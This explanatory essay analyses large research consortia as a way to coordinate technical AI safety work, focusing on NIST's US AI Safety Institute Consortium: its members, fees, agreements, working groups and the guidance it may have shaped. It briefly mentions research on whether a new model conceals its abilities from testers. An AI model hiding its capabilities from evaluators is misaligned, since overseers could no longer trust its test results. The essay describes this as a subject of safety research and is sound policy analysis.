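# Large consortia of government, industry and academia as a way to coordinate technical AI safety research

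## What a research consortium is and how it could help AI safety research

A research consortium is a standing group of separate organisations that agree to do research together, or to pay for it together, under common rules. American gas and electricity companies ran such groups before 1984, and semiconductor makers followed a few years later. Since 2023 governments have tried consortia for artificial intelligence (AI), including for technical AI safety research. This research covers ways to measure, prevent and correct harmful behaviour or misuse of AI systems, but not AI policy. The largest of these consortia belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, and has brought together more than 280 organisations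 by NIST's count.

Companies, universities and public laboratories all work on AI safety, often on the same problems and mostly without seeing each other's data. A consortium might help them achieve more than they would separately, or it might take up staff time in meetings and put a common label on work already under way. The outcome depends largely on the members' incentives, which economists have studied for decades in other industries.

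### What counts as a consortium

Consortia were rare in the United States before 1984 because companies feared that joint research with competitors would break antitrust law. That year, Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating the venture as automatically illegal. The act also reduces the damages that ventures face if they lose a case, provided they have registered with the government. US firms formed 575 research joint ventures from 1985 through 1994, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*.

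"Research consortium" is a broad term. In *Leveraging Public Investments with Private Sector Partnerships*, Toole and Naseem (2004) define a research partnership as any structured relationship that brings several participants together to do research towards one or more objectives, and they acknowledge that this definition is too broad to work with easily. According to a Government of Canada study, technology consortia include direct competitors, unlike most other corporate alliances, and each member often contributes less than a partner in another kind of alliance would.

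Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with a consortium. In a grant programme, a funder chooses among applicants, and each winner answers to the funder and has no obligations to the others. A standards committee specifies what a product or procedure should look like. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe such documents as codifications of existing knowledge, not purely academic research. The US consortium keeps research and standard-setting apart. One group of its members writes "zero drafts" of standards, which then go into a separate process led by the private sector, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. A bilateral testing agreement commits two parties to examining particular systems, as the US and UK AI Safety Institutes did when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Real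 bodies mix these forms. For example, several funders might form a consortium to pool their money, then run a grant programme for researchers.

Members of a consortium also don't necessarily work closely together. They may only coordinate, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as agreeing on common goals and pursuing them independently, rather than collaborate, which means pursuing the goals jointly. Their example of coordination is the ministerial statement that 27 nations and the European Union signed at Seoul in 2024, which affirmed a shared intent but set up no joint effort to act on it.

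### Six ways a consortium could help

If five laboratories each plan to build a test of whether an AI model can assist a cyberattack, comparing plans early lets one build the test while the other four work on something else. This requires members to disclose unfinished research and trust each other to deliver it. Adding members helps only while there is more work that can be done separately, and each new member brings another set of plans to reconcile. Duplication can also be useful. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of research priorities in AI safety, points out that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment. A second team that builds its own test may expose a flaw the first team missed.

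Pooling costs matters most where equipment is expensive. Some safety experiments need a lot of computing power because the models are so large, and Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared international computing cluster for such experiments, modeled on CERN or the International Space Station. Members have to contribute money or machine time, and in theory a larger membership lowers each member's share. They also note that ITER, a fusion project funded jointly by rival powers, is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on track to outpace it.

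A large membership probably helps most with aggregation, which means combining members' separate data, methods or judgements into one result. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. If members agreed on a definition of an incident and reported their own cases, each new member would add cases that no other member had. Members can also pool expertise, such as the knowledge of languages and cultures needed to test a language model in many languages. New members add more when they differ from existing ones, since a tenth company with the same data as the other nine adds little. In a game-theoretic model by Mariko Sakakibara, a firm gains more shared knowledge from a consortium when the other members come from diverse industries.

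A consortium could also help its members agree on how to measure results. Two laboratories that question the same model with different prompts and scoring rules cannot compare their findings. A shared test, with a common task, dataset and scoring method, solves this problem if members run it on their own systems and report even poor results. Each organisation that adopts the test makes it more useful to the others. However, Bucknall and colleagues observe that states and companies tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests. Involving more organisations in writing the test brings in more of these interests, so it may be better for a small group to write a test that many organisations use. Wide use also makes the test harder to protect. Song and colleagues want evaluation materials kept secure so that developers cannot game them, which is more difficult when hundreds of organisations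 have access than when five do.

Outside researchers can study the internal workings of a closed model only if its developer gives them access. A consortium could settle the terms once instead of leaving every university to negotiate alone, but this depends on the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If they decline, adding more universities does not make up for it. Every additional person with access also raises the risk of a leak, so Song and colleagues call for secure infrastructure that would allow thorough outside testing while protecting intellectual property and preventing theft of the model. A company can join the US consortium without giving anyone access to a model, because NIST asks members to contribute "expertise, products, data, and/or models".

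A consortium could also direct attention to problems that no single member has a commercial reason to study. One of the US consortium's subgroups is responsible for identifying and ranking gaps in the science of AI evaluation. Many members will notice more gaps than a few would, but they will also find it harder to agree on which gap matters most, because each has a favourite, and they may produce a long list instead of choosing. Even a good ranking will only make a difference if at least one member moves people or money to the problem at the top.

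### Free-riding

In all six cases, one member bears a cost and other members get part of the benefit. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) worked out what happens when each member considers only its own interest. Suppose a reliable safety test costs 100 to build, would be worth 30 to each of ten organisations, and can be used by anyone once it exists. An organisation that built the test alone would lose 70, so none does. Yet the test would be worth 300 to the ten together. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 10 and be 20 better off.

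However, each organisation would gain more by not paying. If nine organisations build the test without the tenth, the tenth still gets its 30 without paying. Economists call it free-riding when someone benefits from a shared result but leaves others to pay for it.

Olson's condition for one member to provide the good alone is F > C/V, where C is the cost, V is the benefit to the whole group and F is the fraction of V that the member receives. In the example, F is 0.1 and C/V is 0.33, so the condition fails. It would hold for an organisation that valued the test at more than 100. Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged", because that member will build the test for its own sake and the others will use it for free. Even then, the group tends to get less of the good than it could use. If an improvement to the test cost 40 and was worth 30 to each of the ten organisations, none of them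 would make it alone, although it would be worth 300 to the group.

Group size enters through what happens when somebody leaves. The table shows the arithmetic for three groups that share the cost of 100 equally.

| Organisations sharing the cost | Share of each | Net gain of each | Rise in the others' share if one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 290 | 0.34 | 29.66 | 0.001 |

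With four organisations, a single departure would raise each remaining member's share to 33.3, which is more than the test is worth to them. The project would collapse, and because all four know this, each has a reason to stay. With ten, a departure would raise the other nine members' bills by 11 per cent, and they might retaliate by withholding their own contributions. Olson regards the outcome in groups of this size as open. With 290 members, roughly the size of the US consortium, an equal share falls to about 0.34, and a departure adds about a thousandth of a unit to everyone else's bill, which nobody notices. Each member's share is very small, but not paying it also has very little consequence. Olson concludes that such groups will not act unless somebody compels the members or offers "selective incentives", rewards that go only to those who contribute. Early sight of results or access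 to a model could serve as such a reward. Organising costs also grow with membership.

The argument has weak points. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, reply that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. The example partly supports them. One organisation's use of the test takes nothing from another's, so the original ten still gain 30 each when 280 more join, and a group of 290 is more likely than a group of ten to include one that values the test at over 100. People in laboratory experiments also cooperate more than the theory predicts. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people provided a public good even when one person's contribution made almost no difference. Companies with shareholders and legal departments may be less generous than volunteers in an experiment, though. Congleton (2015), in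 *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, takes a middle position, arguing that politics, technology and culture, as well as size, help determine which groups can act.

The number of members in a consortium matters less than whether anyone would notice if one of them didn't contribute. That is a good reason to divide a large consortium into working groups with one technical task each, since a missing member is easy to notice in a group of eight.

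### Spillovers, and what rivals can afford to share

A spillover is a benefit of one organisation's research that reaches organisations that did not pay for it, which lets them free-ride. *R&D cooperation or competition?* (Belleflamme, 2010) treats the extent of spillovers as a key variable in whether cooperation or competition does more for innovation. A company has little reason to invest alone if its competitors will get the results anyway, but a joint project lets those who benefit share the cost.

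In a 1986 model by the economist Michael Katz, summarised in Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), a firm's effective research is its own spending plus whatever spills over from other members. If two firms each spend 50 and half of each firm's work is useful to the other, each has the equivalent of 75. A consortium can therefore leave its members better off even when they spend less than before. But when two members sell the same product, research that cuts both firms' costs lowers prices and leaves neither with more profit, so both spend less on research. Branstetter and Sakakibara studied Japanese government-sponsored consortia and found better results where potential spillovers were high and where the research was basic. Results were somewhat worse among close competitors, but that relationship was weak.

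Research contracts suggest that competitors are more willing to share costs than expertise. Majewski, in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, read the agreements of 142 US research ventures. Direct competitors were more likely to hire a third party to do the research, which let them share costs and avoid duplication without exposing their know-how. Many other ventures divided the phases of the work among different firms' laboratories, with little obvious collaboration. Only about 15 per cent of registered ventures had submitted their contracts, so the pattern may not hold for the rest.

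Companies therefore tend to confine joint work to precompetitive research, whose results rivals can share without losing a competitive advantage. Much safety research arguably fits this description. Song and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards, and they argue that no company or country benefits from an AI incident. In Katz's terms, a company loses sales if it gives a rival a better product method, but sharing a safety method may spare it the consequences of the rival's accident. Governments have reasoned this way about more dangerous technology. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

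But some safety methods also make better products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This can make the model both safer and more capable. Testing can also reveal sensitive information. To find out the worst a model can do, evaluators use techniques that draw out its best performance, and a competitor can use the same techniques commercially. Tests for help with chemical or biological weapons may involve information that governments keep secret. A dishonest partner could also plant a hidden weakness in software that the members build together. Bucknall and colleagues weigh such risks for rival states, and judge that working together on protocols and on ways of verifying claims about AI systems is less difficult than on evaluations and infrastructure. Companies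 under one government face fewer of the security problems, but they still face the commercial ones, and the US consortium works mostly on evaluation.

### Additionality

A consortium can publish useful work and still have made no difference, if its members would have done the same work without it. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the body or programme in question. Falk, in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D Subsidies*, distinguishes three forms in the case of public research subsidies: companies spend more of their own money on research (input), they get better results such as higher productivity (output), or they permanently change how they operate (behavioural). The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* likewise urges evaluators to ask how public money alters the conduct and direction of research as well as its amount. For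 a consortium in AI safety, these ideas come down to three questions that one can put to any case:

1. Did members start work that they would not otherwise have done?
2. Did members drop or redirect work because of what they learned or agreed there?
3. Did others use the result?

Showing that a consortium led to new work requires comparing members with non-members, because the organisations that join are rarely typical. Branstetter and Sakakibara consider this selection problem probably the greatest difficulty in measuring how government support affects commercial research, because only firms with strong research capabilities take part, and they would have done well anyway. They address it by comparing the change among members with the change among similar non-members. If member laboratories publish ten papers on a topic in the year before they join and sixteen in the year after, while similar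 non-members go from ten to fourteen, the consortium accounts for at most two of the six additional papers.

Dropped work is harder to see because it leaves no publication, but dropping it can still be a success. A laboratory that cancels a test because another member is building the same one saves money, even though a count of its projects would show a decline. A consortium can also do harm by redirecting effort, for example when a researcher gives up experiments to sit in meetings.

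A document published by a consortium counts as a result only if others use it. Downloads and endorsements are weak evidence of use. The evidence is stronger when a developer runs the consortium's test before releasing a model, or when a laboratory outside the consortium builds on its data. It is stronger still if nothing equivalent was available elsewhere.

None of this is easy to measure with a statistic. A European Commission report on business research grants concludes that the trend towards econometric measurement of spending and output needs a counterweight, and *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy* finds that studies of changed behaviour lack a proper unit of analysis because they still treat the firm as a black box. In a consortium of 280 organisations, the sensible unit is the team or the project. A company with thousands of employees may send two to a working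 group, and any change would appear in their work long before it appeared in the company's research budget.

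## The US AI Safety Institute Consortium: members, rules and money

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST new duties. Three days later NIST invited companies, universities, non-profits and government agencies to help build a "new measurement science" for AI, in the consortium's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). NIST had already written the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of an AI system. Applying the guide requires testing these systems, and NIST acknowledged in the notice that the testing methods needed improvement.

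Applicants only had to write a letter of interest describing the role they wanted, their expertise, and the products, data or other technical capabilities they would bring. Acceptable expertise ranged from red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures) to psychometrics and economic analysis. NIST took complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, so it did not rank applicants by the quality of their research as a grant programme would. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, said that any organisation interested in AI safety could take part if it had something of this kind to contribute.

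NIST received more than 600 letters, by its own count, in the 75 days to 15 January 2024. On 8 February, Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, launched the consortium with more than 200 members. NIST placed it inside the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit to research and test advanced AI. By its first in-person meeting in December 2024 (described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*), the consortium had more than 290 members, nearly half of the organisations that had written. The member list that NIST published in October 2026 has only about 190 entries, probably because NIST asked existing members to sign an amended agreement that year and some have not signed.

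### Who joined

The list of inaugural members that NIST published in February 2024 has 225 entries. One non-profit, Humane Intelligence, appears twice, which leaves 224 organisations.

| Type of member | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 5 | 2% | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other companies | 112 | 50% | Apple, Deere & Company, Pfizer, Visa |
| Universities and their institutes | 38 | 17% | Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Syracuse |
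| Safety research groups | 6 | 3% | METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research |
| Other non-profits | 60 | 27% | RAND, MLCommons, National Retail Federation |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% | State of Kansas |

The table includes the five members that NIST marked as provisional. It counts subsidiaries and university centres separately where NIST did, so Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub counts as a separate member and the University of Oklahoma appears twice. "Other non-profits" includes trade associations, think tanks and non-profit hospitals. Safety research groups are organisations that mainly do technical research on the risks of advanced AI models. Besides the three in the table, they include the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and SaferAI.

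Some of these classifications are debatable. Amazon, Cohere, Inflection AI and Stability AI also trained general-purpose models, and counting them as frontier developers would raise that group to nine. EleutherAI, which builds and studies open models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, could be counted as safety research groups. With these additions, each group would still make up no more than about 4 per cent of the membership.

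Most members use AI or advise on it. The list had ten banks, card networks and investment firms, twice the number of frontier developers, as well as a seed company and the New York Public Library. The US Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, called the consortium the "largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date" in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, but many members had no obvious team of that kind.

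Banks and hospitals see how AI systems fail in daily use, so they could add a lot to a shared collection of incidents, but they have much less to offer a study of whether a new model conceals its abilities from testers. The eleven frontier developers and safety groups matter most for that kind of research. All eleven are still on the 2026 list, although the consortium seems to have lost about a hundred members. The list has also gained SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

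### The case for a broad membership

At the consortium's launch, Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, gave two reasons for its size in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*. She said that the agency needed diverse experience and expertise, and that an open and inclusive process "helps to increase buy-in" so that organisations put the guidance into practice. Her example was the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had developed in this way.

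The second reason is the better argument for having hundreds of members. A few dozen well-chosen experts could probably supply most of the technical knowledge for a guideline on red-teaming, but a bank that helped write the guideline may be more willing to follow it. The statements NIST collected from members for the launch slightly support this idea. Preamble, an AI security company, had taken part in the first drafting of the framework, and Workday, a maker of personnel software, called itself one of the first companies to implement it. Neither company claimed that involvement in the drafting had led to adoption.

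Several members argued that the problem was too big for any one organisation, including the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that evaluates technology for the government, and the University of Notre Dame. Notre Dame added that neither technologists nor government agencies could manage AI risks alone. Others were more concerned with representation. UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, wanted the communities that AI affects to have a say in decisions. StateRAMP, which works on security standards for state and local government, offered to represent those governments. Taraaz, a human rights group, offered technical experience in testing AI systems in several languages.

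The safety research groups hoped for progress in measurement. Elizabeth Barnes of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, welcomed such a large empirical effort. Adam Gleave of FAR AI said that most engineering disciplines have technical standards to guide safety testing, but AI had little guidance of any kind. He offered his group's knowledge of adversarial testing and of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and expected his group to use NIST's findings when red-teaming frontier models. If that happened, the consortium would have changed how a safety laboratory works, which is one of the better signs that it achieved something that would not have happened without it.

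Companies with large models were vaguer. Google offered to share its expertise, Meta wanted common standards, and Microsoft looked forward to "long-term, active engagement", but none of them promised access to a model. MLCommons, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks, called the safety tests its working group was already developing an important contribution to NIST's efforts, though it would presumably have built them without the consortium.

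All of these statements are publicity, and most consist of praise for NIST and the member itself. Civic Hacker, a small consultancy, was unusually specific, listing personnel, software, prototypes and technical memos as its contribution.

### The five working groups

In the founding notice NIST made the consortium responsible for nine kinds of work. By the launch it had arranged the technical part of this programme under five headings, and each became the subject of a working group:

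1. **Risk management for generative AI.** This group was to adapt the AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.
2. **Synthetic content.** Its task was guidance and tools for establishing where digital content comes from, including watermarks that identify a picture or recording as the product of AI.
3. **Capability evaluations.** Members were to develop benchmarks and guidance for finding out what a model can do, especially what it can do that is harmful, and to help make testing environments available.
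4. **Red-teaming.** This group covered the methods and skills needed to attack a system productively.
5. **Safety and security.** Its subject was secure development of generative AI, with special attention to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that someone could also turn to seriously harmful ends.

Most of this work is about measuring harmful behaviour or documenting good practice. Little of it concerns how to train models to avoid such behaviour, although NIST had included interpretability among the kinds of expertise it sought. This focus is natural for a measurement agency, but it meant that the consortium addressed only part of technical AI safety research. A laboratory working on new training methods would have had no obvious group to join.

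These five groups were so large that free-riding was hard to notice. If each of the 290 members had joined exactly one group, the average group would have had 58 members, and any member joining a second would have raised that average. A group of 58 can hold a useful seminar, but it would have to split into smaller teams to build a test.

### What members agreed to do

Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, the standard US contract under which outside organisations do research with a federal laboratory. NIST left open the possibility of a separate agreement for organisations that cannot legally sign one (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*, 2023). NIST released the text of the consortium's CRADA in December 2023.

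Under the CRADA, members do their research "on a reasonable efforts basis". Such wording obliges a party to make a genuine attempt but not to achieve a result. A member that sends one employee to an occasional call could plausibly claim to have met the standard. The wording is not specific to AI, since NIST also uses it in an agreement for a consortium at its cybersecurity centre.

NIST also expects each member to join at least one working group. This gives every organisation a place to contribute and commits it to more than nominal membership. But members choose their own groups, so if forty organisations want to discuss risk management and four want to build tests for dangerous capabilities, the expectation does nothing to move people from the first group to the second.

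NIST's consortium manager has final authority over the consortium's work. The manager can therefore settle disputes among the hundreds of members and stop a large company from blocking a guideline it dislikes. The manager can also put a neglected problem on the agenda, so the consortium can set priorities more easily than a body that needs everyone's consent. The drawback is that members can only advise on the programme, and its priorities can change with the government's even if they disagree.

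NIST gives members no money, though it can offer staff time and expertise in measurement. Members pay for their own work, as is standard in NIST's consortia. This rule affects members unevenly. A large company can assign a salaried engineer to a working group for a few days a month, while a grant-funded university laboratory has to take the time from a project that someone else is funding. The rule also limits NIST's influence as manager, because NIST can declare a problem urgent but cannot use the agreement to pay anyone to work on it.

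### What the fees could buy

Members pay $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's report at the launch, *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. Other NIST consortia charge far more. NIST's 2020 notice *Flow Cytometry Standards Consortium* set a minimum of $25,000 a year, or contributions of the same value, for a group that works on measuring cells with lasers. NIST asks for at least $10,000 for a consortium on 3D-printed buildings.

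If all 290 members paid the full $1,000 annual fee, the total would be $290,000. The true figure may have been lower if some members had waivers or separate arrangements.

NIST had about 3,400 staff and a yearly budget of just over $1.6 billion at the time, according to VentureBeat. That is roughly $470,000 per employee, including buildings, equipment and grants. By this crude measure, the consortium's entire fee income would support about three-fifths of one NIST employee. In practice it might pay for a coordinator, some software and an annual meeting. Split evenly among the five working groups, it would give each $58,000, which is less than most AI researchers earn in a year.

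The consortium's fee income could not pay for a grant programme, a team of engineers to maintain a set of tests, or much of the computing needed for experiments on large models. In January 2024 a bipartisan group of senators sought $10 million to help set up the AI Safety Institute, 34 times the most the consortium could collect in fees. SEMATECH, the American semiconductor consortium, had a budget of about $200 million a year in its early years. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told VentureBeat that the institute was an "unfunded mandate".

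The members' time was potentially worth much more than their fees. If each of the 290 members gave one employee's time for one day a month, that would add up to 3,480 working days a year, or about 15 people working full time. Fifteen good researchers could accomplish a lot in a year, but 290 part-time participants would achieve less in the same hours, because they would need part of each day to catch up with what the others had done.

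A low fee helps a consortium attract many kinds of members. A fee of $25,000 would have raised $7.25 million from 290 members, but it would probably have kept out small non-profits such as Taraaz or Queer in AI, which have some of the knowledge of languages and communities that NIST wanted. The drawback is that paying $1,000 is almost no evidence of an applicant's commitment, since a bank or a consultancy might pay that much just for the right to call itself a member.

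The consortium's rules therefore support cost-pooling less than any other mechanism. Members can save money by using each other's methods, but they have no common fund for anything too expensive for one member alone.

### How the results were to come together

Under the CRADA, members send their results to NIST, which combines them and publishes the collective results. Members may publish their own results only after NIST has published the collective ones.

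Suppose six members each try to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, each with a different set of questions. Separately, they would publish six success rates that nobody could compare. NIST could ask all six for their questions and scores, work out why the rates differ, and write one procedure that accounts for the differences. It suits this job because it specialises in measurement and has no product to sell. This arrangement is a good way to combine results and develop common measurements, provided that NIST has enough staff. That could be difficult with 290 possible contributors and almost no fee income.

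The order of publication protects the joint result, because no member can publish its own part first and claim the credit. But if one of the six finishes in March and NIST publishes in November, that member has to wait eight months. Academics depend on early publication for their careers, and a finding about a particular AI model can lose much of its value within months as developers release new models. A university group with a striking result might prefer to do the work outside the consortium and publish when it likes.

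Inventions that members make under the agreement go into the public domain, so anyone may use them without a licence. This rule works well for developing a shared test, but it also confines the consortium to precompetitive research. Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up among the first members, develops commercial software for testing AI systems and maintains LangCheck, an open-source toolkit for evaluating language models. It could discuss LangCheck in a working group without losing anything, but it would have strong reason to withhold ideas for its commercial software.

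Because the results are public, a company that doesn't join the consortium can still read its guidelines and use its inventions. Members gain only an earlier view of the work and some influence over it, which is a fairly weak version of the selective incentives that Olson thought large groups need.

Members may also give NIST proprietary information, which NIST does not share with other members outside the federal government. A company could thus report an embarrassing failure of its model to NIST without informing its competitors. If twenty companies did so, NIST could publish the pattern without naming them, revealing something that no single company would have disclosed. This is probably the agreement's most valuable provision for combining sensitive data.

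It does much less for members who want to learn from each other directly. If two laboratories are building the same test and both treat their plans as proprietary, NIST may see the duplication while neither laboratory does. NIST could suggest that they talk, but it could not show either of them the other's plan. Similarly, a university that joins gains no right to examine a developer's data.

### Testing of specific models

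The agreement completely excludes testing specific models for national security risks. Members may study in general how to measure whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and NIST reported discussions of this at the December 2024 meeting. But they may not run the test on a particular company's model under the agreement.

The exclusion is reasonable because such a test can involve classified knowledge of weapons, and its results may show how to misuse a product already on the market. Neither should be shared with a body of more than 200 members, including foreign companies.

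The AI Safety Institute arranged this kind of testing outside the consortium. In 2024 it signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), from ANSI, which coordinates American standards, notes that both companies were already consortium members. Membership evidently did not give the institute the access it wanted. In November 2024 the institute also formed a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose experts come from several cabinet departments and federal agencies, according to Smith (2024) in *US Government Team Formed to Serve as AI Watchdog*.

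The consortium's other members lose more than a few sensitive experiments, because people who design a test usually improve it by running it on a strong model and finding out where it fails. A working group could propose a method, but government staff and the developer would try it on an unreleased model, and the group would learn only what they chose to share. This affects the safety research groups most, because the agreement gives them no access to frontier models.

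Technical methods may eventually reduce the conflict between secrecy and outside testing. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is studying ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the test confidential. This work falls under a separate CRADA with the non-profit OpenMined, which NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

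## What the US consortium produced and how its aims were changed

The consortium's members first met in person in December 2024, ten months after its launch. They presented three pieces of work at the University of Maryland, and NIST's short account of that meeting is probably the most detailed public description of anything the consortium has done. Around the same time, NIST was issuing guidance on generative AI, synthetic content and the misuse of large models. The documents contain little evidence that consortium members produced this guidance, although its subjects closely match those of the consortium's working groups.

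### The work that members presented in 2024

One presentation was about voluntary reporting. Members had worked on a template that organisations could use to share data on how they manage the risks of generative AI. If a bank found that its chatbot invented account numbers and a hospital found that its own invented drug doses, both could record the failure, the test that exposed it and the remedy under the same headings. NIST could then look for patterns across hundreds of reports. The project suits a large and varied membership well, but the template is useful only if organisations fill it in, and NIST does not appear to have published it.

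Other members had studied how to evaluate whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They divided the problem into capability assessment (what the model can do), threat modelling (who might misuse it and how) and evaluation methodology (how to test it). These parts depend on each other, because a high score on virology questions means little unless the testers know whether a likely attacker lacks the knowledge or lacks a laboratory.

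Members also assessed safeguards against deliberate misuse, including those for models that developers offer as an online service. The developer of such a service can block requests and close accounts, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model. The presentation covered challenges and next steps, so it was probably a review of existing methods.

NIST named no paper, dataset or tool that came out of the three projects. Members may have published related work themselves, but they could not publish results of the joint research before NIST did. If NIST publishes nothing, that rule could keep a member's findings private indefinitely.

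### Who contributed to NIST's guidance

NIST's guidance from this period consists of three main documents. One, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), applies NIST's 2023 framework to generative AI. It covers twelve risks, including easier access to information about weapons and "confabulation", in which a model confidently presents something false. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The profile is therefore more useful to a company adopting a chatbot than to a laboratory studying what future models might do.

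NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) reviews ways to establish where digital content comes from. A watermark puts a signal into the pixels or words, while metadata is a separate record attached to the file. Using both can help, because metadata can carry more detail and a robust watermark usually survives when an image moves between platforms. NIST warned that researchers had not fully examined how well many of these techniques work.

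*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is the document closest to technical AI safety research. It is a draft set of voluntary guidelines, mainly for the developers of such models. The institute released a first version in July 2024 and a longer second version in January 2025.

| Document | Who asked for it | Outside help that NIST acknowledged |
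|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile, July 2024 | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 | A public working group, public comments and responses to requests for information |
| Synthetic content report, November 2024 | The same executive order | Public feedback, including responses to a request for information |
| Misuse guidelines, second draft, January 2025 | The same order and a presidential national security memorandum of October 2024 | Comments from more than 70 experts |

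NIST did not name the consortium in the acknowledgements of the profile or the synthetic content report. It also did not mention the consortium in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its announcement of the second draft of the misuse guidelines.

For the generative AI profile, NIST thanked its Generative AI Public Working Group, which was separate from the consortium and which anyone could follow through an online workspace. The public group concentrated on governance, the origins of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. The actions NIST suggests in the profile mainly address these four topics, so the group's influence is visible. The consortium had its own working group on generative AI, and some people may have taken part in both, but NIST did not say what the consortium's group added.

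Some consortium members submitted public comments through the same process as non-members. NIST lists Adobe, which had welcomed the consortium at its launch, among the commenters on the synthetic content draft. EPIC, a privacy organisation, mentioned its consortium membership in its public comment on the misuse guidelines. These members would have had less reason to comment formally if membership had given them a much better way to influence the text, though they may have wanted a public record of views they could also raise privately.

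The influence of public comments is easier to trace than that of advice members gave in working groups, because people outside the consortium can compare only the public comments with the two drafts of the misuse guidelines. The AI Alliance, which sent a detailed response to the first draft, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the centre's earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines. Both organisations have an interest in claiming influence, and other people may have asked for the same changes.

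### A possible contribution on chemical and biological misuse

The consortium's most plausible contribution to the guidance is in an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The institute added the appendix to the second draft of the misuse guidelines about five weeks after the December meeting, and it covers the same three topics as the members' presentation.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that developers model threats by considering several kinds of attacker, such as a lone person with little expertise, a scientist with a doctorate and an organised group with some funding. Developers would then identify the obstacles each attacker faces, which may be technical, such as a lack of laboratory skill, or operational, such as a supplier that screens its customers. The assessment focuses on how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, since a government with its own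 weapons scientists might gain almost nothing from a model that would greatly help a novice.

The appendix also describes several ways to test a model:

- **Automated benchmarks** put hundreds or thousands of questions to the model.
- **Assistant tasks** require it to give practical guidance, such as a full laboratory procedure.
- **Expert assessments** have virologists and other specialists question the model or judge its answers.
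- **Uplift studies** compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

The institute considered uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessments, because they measure what people can accomplish. But they are expensive, and a realistic one could be dangerous. A developer can reduce the danger by having people make a harmless virus that requires similar techniques. It can also compare its model with an older one whose risks are better understood. If the new model does much worse than the older one on questions about laboratory problems, the developer might reasonably conclude that its risk is manageable.

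The consortium members' presentation may have shaped the appendix, or both may have followed a plan that the institute already had. Members such as SecureBio had the knowledge to help with guidance of this kind, and the timing is consistent with their having done so. But the institute's own staff worked with the consortium and wrote the guidelines, so they could have used the same outline for both. The October 2024 memorandum had also instructed the institute to advise developers on testing for these risks.

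### What would have existed without the consortium

NIST would almost certainly have published something on each of the three subjects without the consortium, because the executive order required it to produce guidance on them. The order gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce the generative AI profile, and NIST's editorial board approved the profile on 25 July. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which commented on the synthetic content draft, also noted that NIST had written it in response to the White House.

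The consortium may still have improved the guidance. For example, a hospital might have pointed out that a proposed test was impossible to run on patient data, and NIST might have changed the test. But NIST could have learned of the same problem from public comments. Showing that the consortium made a difference would require an improvement that its members suggested and that nobody had suggested elsewhere, and the published documents don't identify one.

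The reporting template and the safeguards assessment are more likely than the guidance to have depended on the consortium, because NIST presented them as the members' own work. They are also the outputs the public knows least about.

### What the bilateral agreements made possible

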